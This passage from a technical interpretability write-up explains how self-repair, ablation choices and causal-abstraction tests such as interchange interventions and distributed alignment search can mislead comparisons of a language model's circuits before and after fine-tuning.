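The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit are the best-known source of self-repair. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing the three Name Mover Heads raised the eight backup heads' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

Self-repair can also occur without any component taking over the ablated component's role. Suppose one component adds x to a logit, and a later component subtracts 0.7x in response. Ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a head like this in GPT-2 small. It is one of the two heads that lower the correct name's logit in the IOI task. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. *Copy Suppression*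 attributes 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to this mechanism.

MLP layers can do the same. Rushing and Nanda traced some of the effect to small sets of neurons. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron often offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect, and which neurons did this depended on the prompt.

The final normalisation is a less obvious source. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the result for a head with no later heads or MLP layers to respond:

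Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

S and S′ are the sizes the normalisation divides by before and after the ablation. Suppose the right answer's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

This can distort comparisons between checkpoints because fine-tuning often raises the right answer's logit. If the logit were 25 in the fine-tuned model and everything else stayed the same, the change would be 0.50 − 0.51, or −0.01. The head would look useless even though its direct effect was still 0.5.

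Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting each measurement to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the figure as up to 30% of the self-repair. Because these are different quantities, the figure is best treated as a sign that normalisation's contribution can be substantial.

### A response that exists before the ablation

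*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that compensate for an ablated signal already oppose that signal in the intact model, and that ablation only removes what they oppose. The name "self-repair" suggests instead that the model detects damage and reacts to it.

They tested this with pairs of true and false statements that differed in one fact. In each of four instruction-tuned models, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53–57% of the margin between the answers "true" and "false". They moved these core neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement to their values on its opposite, and measured how the effects of later units changed. The relationship was roughly a straight line:

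E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the later unit's effect on the margin. At λ = 1 the core neurons have their normal activations, at 0 they carry no information about truth, and at −1 they carry the opposite statement's signal. A negative slope γ means the unit contributes more to the right answer as the core's signal weakens.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the effects at intermediate values fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). A backup that activated only when the signal fell below some threshold would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

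Ahmad and colleagues present this as a single explanation of self-repair, but Rushing and Nanda doubt that there is one. The evidence is good for this task, but the search covered only units whose outputs favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so it could miss a dormant backup. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test fitted the straight line, all with negative slopes.

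### Measuring direct and total effects in both checkpoints

The simplest remedy is to measure the direct and total effects on the same prompts in both checkpoints. In the first example, the direct effect is 2 before and after fine-tuning, so the change in the total effect must come from later components. In the second, the direct effect doubles while the total effect falls, which shows that the head's contribution and the compensation both grew.

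The gap between a head's direct and total effects can measure self-repair for heads that write the answer, but not for heads that mainly influence other heads. An S-Inhibition Head, for example, acts mainly through the Name Mover Heads, so most of its gap is its ordinary influence rather than self-repair. For such a head, path patching into the Name Mover Heads gives a more useful comparison.

### Holding later components fixed

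An experimenter can also prevent self-repair by ablating a head while freezing later components at their outputs from the intact run. Freezing all later heads, MLP layers and the normalisation leaves only the head's direct effect.

Freezing a few suspected backups measures how much compensation they provide. After removing the Name Mover Heads, Gong and colleagues froze the eight known backups at their normal outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27, but the standard deviation was 0.37, so the random comparison is imprecise.

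Ablation with frozen activations measures a different effect from ordinary ablation. In the suppression example, the frozen second component still contributes −0.7x in response to a signal that has been removed, so the logit falls by the full x. This is the right number for deciding whether fine-tuning changed what the first component writes. If the first component were actually missing from the network, the logit would fall by only 0.3x, because the second component would stop subtracting 0.7x.

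Freezing everything would also make an S-Inhibition Head look unimportant, since the head acts through components that would be frozen. When comparing checkpoints, the frozen values should come from the same checkpoint as the ablated head. Otherwise the experiment also patches one model's activations into the other.

### Ablating the backups too

Joint ablation removes a head and its suspected backups together. Suppose a single backup is responsible for all the self-repair in the first example and contributes nothing in the intact model. Ablating the head alone lowers the logit by 0.5 in the base model and 1.5 in the fine-tuned one, but ablating both components lowers it by 2 in each model. The equal joint effects show that fine-tuning changed the backup's response.

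In GPT-2 small, ablating the Name Mover Heads and the eight known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so measuring each part separately misses much of their combined effect.

The difficulty is finding the backups. Gong and colleagues measure how much ablating each remaining head changes the model's predictions, before and after they remove a chosen set of heads. They then rank the remaining heads by the increase:

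growth = effect with the chosen set removed − effect in the intact model

On the IOI task, this method ranked a known backup head above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. With other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The ranking therefore depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much their removal disturbed the model.

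The growth score worked less well beyond this circuit. In 12 tests on four kinds of heads, its average rank correlation with the repair measured by freezing heads was only 0.12. The score can be used to choose candidates, but they still need a freezing or joint-ablation test. The search also has to cover both checkpoints, because fine-tuning may create new backups.

### Different ablations remove different amounts

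The same ablation can change a neuron's activation more in one checkpoint than in the other. Suppose a neuron's activation in the base model is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Fine-tuning shifts both values down by 2, to 1 and −1, and later components adjust to the shift. The difference between true and false is still 2, so the neuron carries the same information. But setting the neuron to zero on a true statement lowers its activation by 3 in the base model and by only 1 in the fine-tuned model.

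In the base model, zero is twice as far from the midpoint as the value for a false statement, so the ablation acts like an exaggerated "false" signal. In the fine-tuned model, zero is the midpoint. If later components respond in proportion, as Ahmad and colleagues found, they will compensate three times as much in the base model. Replacing the activation with its value on the matching false statement avoids this problem, because it lowers the activation by 2 in both checkpoints.

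Some apparent repair arises because ablation puts the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce. Rushing and Nanda tested this with a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation could respond. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the right answer's logit, even though the head had been adding to it. This repair seems to be a side effect of changing the residual stream's size, though they had at first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally.

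For another head in the same layer, zero ablation reduced the normalisation scale on every token Rushing and Nanda examined, mean ablation on 99%, and substituting values from other text on 91%. They suggest either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation. If compensation disappears under either change, later heads and MLP layers probably didn't cause it.

The backup heads in the IOI circuit pass this test. With normalisation frozen, they kept about 80% of the growth that Gong and colleagues had measured. Normalisation also mattered little in the experiments on true and false statements, where it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the units that Ahmad and colleagues checked. They exchanged the values of only one or two neurons, which may be why the stream's size changed so little.

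### Self-repair before and after fine-tuning

At least two studies have measured self-repair across fine-tuning. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences and tracked the self-repair of one Name Mover Head. Self-repair increased steadily with training until it changed abruptly. They suggest that fine-tuning created more backup heads.

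The increase is hard to interpret because all the relevant quantities grew. The model's logit difference, for example, rose from about 3.6 to 11.6 over three epochs (passes through the training data). Self-repair measured in logits could therefore rise even if later components restored the same share of the head's contribution. Chhabra and colleagues don't report that share, and they examined only one head.

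After three epochs of fine-tuning, a former backup head's direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8 logits, and the head attended and copied like a Name Mover Head. An experimenter who used the base model's list of backup heads would misclassify it in the fine-tuned model.

Ahmad and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of their four models. They gave both versions the same text without a chat template and used only statement pairs that both got right. The compensating units they had found in the tuned models also compensated in the base models. For three of the models, they report how much of the margin lost to the intervention was restored by these units.

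| Model | Statement pairs | Share restored in the base model | Share restored in the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 535 | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 470 | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 423 | 24–25% | 8–11% |

The restored share was smaller after instruction tuning in all three, but the compensation was often larger in logits. In Mistral, one neuron's contribution reached 1.65 logits in the base model and 3.00 in the tuned one, but the total margin had grown about sevenfold, so the neuron restored a smaller share of it. Whether self-repair increased therefore depends on whether we measure it in logits or as a share of the margin.

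A difference of this size could noticeably distort a comparison. If later components restore 25% of a component's contribution in the base model and 10% in the tuned model, its total effect rises from 75% to 90% of its direct effect. The component would look 20% more important even if its direct effect were unchanged. The result may not apply to other behaviours, though, since it comes from one task and a few neurons. Some of the interventions also pushed the core neurons well beyond their natural activations.

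A more complete experiment would combine the remedies:

1. Choose prompts that both checkpoints answer correctly, and give both the same tokens. Include a third checkpoint, fine-tuned on unrelated data, as a control.
2. Measure every late head's direct and total effects in each checkpoint, using replacement activations from matched prompts.
3. Divide the self-repair into contributions from later heads, MLP layers and normalisation.
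4. Search for backups separately in each checkpoint, then ablate each head together with every backup found for it in any checkpoint.
5. Report self-repair in logits and as a share of the direct effect. Calculate the share from averages over all prompts, because the share on a single prompt can be extreme when the direct effect is small.

If a head had the same direct and joint effects in the base and fine-tuned models but different total effects, fine-tuning would have changed how the backups respond when the head is ablated. If its direct effect differed too, fine-tuning would also have changed what the head itself writes, through either its weights or its input.

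## How can one test whether both checkpoints run the same algorithm?

Ablation can show how much a head matters, but not what information it carries. To test whether two checkpoints run the same algorithm, researchers have to state the algorithm precisely enough to predict what happens when they change one of its steps.

Researchers write the algorithm as a causal model, a set of named variables in which each variable is a function of earlier ones. For example, one algorithm for x + y + z computes the intermediate variable x + y and then adds z, while another computes y + z and then adds x. Both give the right answer on every ordinary input, so running them on such inputs can't distinguish them.

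An interchange intervention can test whether both checkpoints run the same algorithm. Suppose the network adds x, y and z, the original input is (1, 2, 3), and the source input is (4, 5, 7). We run the network on the source input, save the activation at some site, and insert it at the same site in the run on the original input. If the site stores x + y, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it stores y + z, the output should be 1 + 12 = 13.

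The source input has to separate all the plausible alternatives. The table shows the predicted output for each variable that the site might store.

| Variable stored at the site | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (4, 6, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 10 |
| z | 10 | 15 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 13 | 18 |
| y + z | 13 | 19 |
| x + y + z | 16 | 22 |

An output of 13 with the source (4, 5, 7) could mean that the site stores either x + z or y + z. The source (4, 6, 12) gives a different output for every row.

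Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that this measure equals ordinary accuracy if the original and source inputs are always the same. Swaps that shouldn't change the answer are therefore easy to pass. On a true-or-false task, about half of random swaps may be of this kind, so a site that the network ignores could score 50%. It helps to report the accuracy separately for swaps that should change the answer.

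### Separate tests and cross-checkpoint swaps

The simplest way to compare two checkpoints is to test the same causal model in each one separately. In each test, the original and source runs come from the same checkpoint, so both checkpoints can pass even if they encode x + y differently.

A checkpoint that often gets ordinary sums wrong will also get many swaps wrong. Suppose the base model has an accuracy of 0.60 and an interchange accuracy of 0.57, while the fine-tuned model has 0.95 and 0.90. Each interchange accuracy is about 95% of that checkpoint's ordinary accuracy, even though the two interchange accuracies are far apart. As with attribution scores, the comparison is cleaner on inputs that both checkpoints answer correctly.

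A stricter test patches an activation from one checkpoint into the other. We run the fine-tuned model on (4, 5, 7) and insert its activation for x + y into the base model's run on (1, 2, 3). If the base model answers 12 (9 + 3), it can use the fine-tuned model's value of x + y. We then repeat the test in the other direction.

CMAP also moves activations between checkpoints, but it uses the same input in both runs. If that input is (1, 2, 3), the right answer is 6 whether the site stores x + y, y + z or the final sum. CMAP can therefore show that the fine-tuned activation improves the base model's answer, but not which variable the activation carries.

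If a variable passes the separate tests but fails the cross-checkpoint swap, fine-tuning may only have changed how the model encodes that variable. The separate tests are therefore needed to interpret a failed swap.

### What the box-tracking heads carry

Prakash and colleagues used interchange interventions to identify the roles of the heads in their box-tracking circuit. In a shortened example, the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, then asks about Box X. The source prompts all put a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and each asks about a different box.

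| Information tested | Box in the source question | Answer if the heads carry that information |
|---|---|---|
| Object | B | Cup |
| Box label | Y | Pot |
| Position | C | Cross |

The source question about Box C distinguishes two of the possibilities. If the heads carry the object, the model should answer "computer", but if they carry the object's position, it should answer "cross", the third object in the original prompt.

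The team used 1,000 examples to train a mask for each kind of information in each group of heads. Training favored heads whose swapped outputs raised the logit of the predicted answer, with a small penalty for each head selected. In Llama-7B, the masks for the object selected all 40 Value Fetcher heads. The masks for the object's position selected five of the seven Position Transmitter heads and 14 of the 20 Position Detector heads. None of the tests revealed a clear role for the Structure Reader heads.

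Prakash and colleagues then tested the selected heads on ten samples of 500 new examples each. They swapped the outputs of the same heads within each of the three fine-tuned models and found that they had the same roles. The Value Fetcher heads passed the object test more often in all the fine-tuned models than in Llama-7B. The two groups of position heads did about as well in Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B as in Llama-7B, and better in FLoat-7B. When the team trained new masks on the larger circuits of Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, the groups again had the same roles.

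The position test is the most informative because "Cross" is not the right answer to either prompt and doesn't appear in the source prompt, so the inserted activations can't simply contain the answer. The object test is weaker evidence about the algorithm, since any late component that carries the finished answer could pass it. The team chose the heads in Llama-7B before testing them in the fine-tuned models, so the agreement doesn't come from choosing different heads to fit each checkpoint.

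"Position" could still mean several things, such as the number of tokens from the start or the object's place in the list of boxes. Prakash and colleagues explored this with 11 more kinds of source prompt, each changing the text in a way that might leave the position signal intact. Swapping the Position Transmitter heads gave the predicted answer 34–38% of the time when the source prompt contained irrelevant text or different commas. The rate fell to 25% when an extra object and box came first in the list, to 20% when the source prompt mentioned extra boxes before the correct object, and to 18% when it said that the object was *not* in the box.

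These results are evidence against a simple token count. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model assigns each object–box pair a number, counting from the start of the prompt, and also tracks how the text relates each object to its box. The highest rate was only 38%, though, so this description of the variable is incomplete. Two checkpoints could both pass the original position test but count positions differently. Running all 11 variants in every checkpoint would test for this.

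### Algorithm steps in pre-training

Tigges and colleagues provide related evidence from pre-training, where the steps of the IOI algorithm stayed stable even as individual heads changed roles. They measured three steps, each as a share of a total ablation effect:

- The share of the heads' direct effect on the answer that comes from Name Mover Heads and copy suppression heads, which lower the logits of repeated tokens.
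- The share of the effect on the Name Mover Heads that comes from S-Inhibition Heads.
- The share of the effect on the S-Inhibition Heads that comes from Duplicate Token Heads and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it.

The team identified the heads of each type again at each checkpoint by testing how they behave, so the Name Mover Heads could be different heads at different checkpoints. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all three shares were generally above 50% once the circuit had formed, and the first was above 70%.

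A stable share means that heads of the same types keep influencing each other, but it doesn't measure interchange accuracy. It might not change even if the S-Inhibition Heads switched from sending a position to sending a name. Tigges and colleagues partly guarded against this by counting a head as an S-Inhibition Head only if the answer weakened when they removed the head's positional information, but not when they removed its information about the name. Swapping names and positions separately at each checkpoint would show whether the balance between the two signals changed.

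### Learning where a variable is stored

Swapping whole heads works only if a head carries little besides the variable of interest. A variable may instead lie along a direction that combines many neurons, each of which also carries other information.

Suppose two neurons hold (2s − t, s + 2t), where s is x + y and t is z, and later layers recover s and t and add them. The neurons hold (3, 9) on the original input (1, 2, 3) and (11, 23) on the source input (4, 5, 7). Replacing s with its source value should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping only the first neuron gives 7.6, and swapping only the second gives 14.4. Because s is encoded along the direction (2, 1), swapping the activation along that direction and keeping the perpendicular component changes the neurons to (15, 15) and gives the predicted 12.

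Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents, learns such directions:

1. Use the causal model to generate many swaps, each with an original input, a source input and a predicted output.
2. Freeze the network's weights, and use gradient descent to train an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the activation, so that swapping the first k rotated coordinates produces the predicted outputs.
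3. Measure the interchange accuracy on swaps that were not part of the training.

The swap replaces the original activation with

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Q h_original + D Q h_source]

where D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis. The experimenter chooses k in the original method, while a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it too.

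High interchange accuracy for x + y doesn't prove the network computes the sum. A subspace that stores x and y separately would also give 12, because the swap replaces both. *Finding Alignments* checks for this by learning a second rotation within the subspace to look for parts that carry the individual inputs. If swapping one part changes only x, the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and the subspace stores the inputs separately.

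We can learn Q in the base model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model. If it still works, the variable lies along much the same directions in both models. If it fails but one trained on the fine-tuned model works, the variable is probably still present at that site but encoded differently. If neither works, the variable may have moved to another layer or token, or the fine-tuned model may no longer compute it.

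### Learned swaps between models

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends DAS to swaps between models. Each model has its own rotation, combined with a scaling factor, and the swap from model j into model i is

h_new = Q_i⁻¹[(I − D)Q_i h_i + D Q_j h_j]

Here h_i comes from the original run and h_j from the source run. Training uses swaps within each model as well as between models, which encourages the rotations to separate the information that affects the model's behaviour from the rest. Grant reports interchange accuracy for the worst direction of transfer, so a high score requires transfer to work in both directions.

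This restricts the test more than stitching does. Stitching replaces the recipient's whole state, so the map only has to produce one state that works for each answer, and it can use information that the donor doesn't use. Grant compared the methods on small recurrent networks that read between 1 and 20 items and then produced the same number of response tokens. Stitching was almost perfect even when its map had only two dimensions, while swaps in the shared subspace needed about four dimensions to work well.

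In another experiment, Grant compared these networks with others trained to round the number of items to a multiple of 3 or give its remainder after division by 4. Separate DAS tests found a single number variable in each kind of network, but the variable transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks. Each network had its own rotation, so a rotated encoding can't explain the weaker transfer. It's possibly because a network trained on remainders can treat 3 and 7 as the same number, while a network that has to reproduce the full count can't. Both would pass a test of "the number" as defined by their own task, so variables with the same name in two causal models aren't necessarily the same.

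Grant also applied the method to copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fine-tuned to produce either toxic or non-toxic text, with three random seeds for each. Transfers between two toxic models worked better than transfers between a toxic and a non-toxic one, but transfers from non-toxic models showed no significant difference between non-toxic and toxic recipients. This is a promising way to compare fine-tuned models, though the experiment measured only how well behaviour in general transferred. It didn't test an algorithm with named steps, so it can't show which intermediate variable the toxic models share.

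### Directions that pass without being used

A learned subspace can pass an interchange test even if the network never uses it. Suppose a site has two coordinates. The first, s, is +1 or −1 depending on the right answer, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would add three times any nonzero value to the logit difference. The model gets its answer by another route, which produces a logit difference of s.

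Suppose DAS finds the direction (1, 1). The original activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0), so swapping along that direction gives (0, 1). Later layers then add 3 to the logit difference, raising it from −1 to +2, and the answer changes as the causal model predicts. The reverse swap works too, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. Yet replacing the site's whole activation would have no effect, because the second coordinate is 0 in both runs.

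Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) and called it an interpretability illusion. The patched direction combines a direction that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output with a dormant one that could affect the output but doesn't vary. Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this description in a published reply. They argued that the same definition would also class some intuitively good explanations as illusions, and that the illusions in the experiments came from how the study trained and evaluated its subspaces.

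The reply is a good reason not to reject every subspace that meets the definition, but it doesn't remove the need for a check. A simple check is to swap the site's whole activation. The causal model has to predict the result of this swap too, since it may change several variables at once. If swapping the whole activation has no effect but swapping one direction within it has a large effect, the second swap has probably activated a dormant route. Grant acknowledges that between-model swaps have a similar weakness, because nothing guarantees that they exclude all extraneous activity. Keeping the shared subspace small reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

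The comparison could be misleading if fine-tuning begins to use a direction that was dormant in the base model. DAS might find a real variable in the fine-tuned model and an artificial route to the same output in the base model. Both models would then pass the test, and a mechanism introduced by fine-tuning would appear to have already existed in the base model.

*Parasite Features* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which linear maps can produce a related error by linking causally unrelated features to imitate the proposed variable. In one test, a more expressive map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. High interchange accuracy for "number" would be misleading in that case, because the swap used gender.

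### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS restricts the map to a rotation, but the general definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
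- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from the activation, compute whatever the proposed algorithm requires, and choose an activation that makes the later layers give the predicted output. The test can then succeed because of computation in the map rather than in the network.

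A non-linear map can match an algorithm to a model that hasn't learned the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) with one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They used invertible neural networks as the maps and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task when trained, but the maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size.

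In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Someone comparing its first and last checkpoints with this map would have concluded that both run the same IOI algorithm, even though the first can't do the task. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. However, it sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

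The non-linear map failed when test prompts used names absent from its training prompts, which is the most useful result for designing a test. Ordinary held-out swaps had not revealed the problem because they reused the training names in new combinations. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs.

However, simple maps can miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues also studied a small network that takes two pairs of vectors and judges whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, interchange accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, while non-linear maps reached almost perfect accuracy in every layer. The non-linear maps may have found variables that the linear ones missed, but they also scored over 80% in networks with random weights, so their high accuracy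 is weak evidence that they did.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in pre-trained language models, although there are examples in smaller networks, so linear maps are a reasonable default. *Parasite Features* allows more flexible maps when simple ones fail, citing growing evidence of complex representations, but calls for rigorous checks that the resulting pathways are real.

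### Making the test hard to pass

Because of these problems, high interchange accuracy in both checkpoints is weak evidence that they run the same algorithm, unless the experiments also tested other explanations fairly and could realistically have ruled out the proposed one.

The held-out swaps should contain new content as well as new combinations. For the IOI task, this means names and sentence templates that were not used to train the map, and for the box task, new objects and labels. A rotation trained on sums with x between 1 and 5 should also work when x is 8, if the model itself can add such numbers. The same held-out set should be used for both checkpoints.

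Researchers should also give rival algorithms the same chance to succeed. Méloux and colleagues describe the usual approach as "what-then-where", because it starts with a proposed algorithm and then searches for activations that match it. If researchers propose only one algorithm, the search can't show that another would have fitted equally well, just as finding one working circuit doesn't rule out others. For x + y + z, they could run DAS for x + y, x + z and y + z, with the same layers, number of dimensions and amount of training data. Suppose the results on held-out swaps are:

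| Proposed variable | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| x + z | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| y + z | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If researchers had tested only x + y, they would have concluded that fine-tuning preserved the algorithm. The full table suggests that the fine-tuned model may instead keep x, y and z separate at that site and add them later, so researchers could find a subspace for any pair. Swapping x alone would test this.

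Two causal models can both correctly describe the same network. Sutter and colleagues tested one algorithm that checks whether the vectors in each of two pairs are equal and another that checks only the left pair. A network that makes both comparisons should pass both tests, because the second algorithm describes fewer of the network's steps. Evidence for one algorithm counts against another only if the two predict different outputs for the same swap.

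The map should be as simple as the task allows, and its form should be fixed before the comparison. A reasonable approach is to start with whole heads, then try a rotation with few dimensions, and report the results for both checkpoints at each level. If the checkpoints agree only under the most flexible map, the agreement may come from the map. Repeating the whole search on a network with random weights shows how much the map can do by itself. An early checkpoint that can't yet do the task is a useful second baseline.

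Even a sound match doesn't establish that both checkpoints compute the variable in the same place. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and a causal model under corresponding interventions may not reveal where each variable is represented. To claim a shared location as well as a shared algorithm, researchers should fix the layer, token position and subspace in one checkpoint, then test them unchanged in the other.
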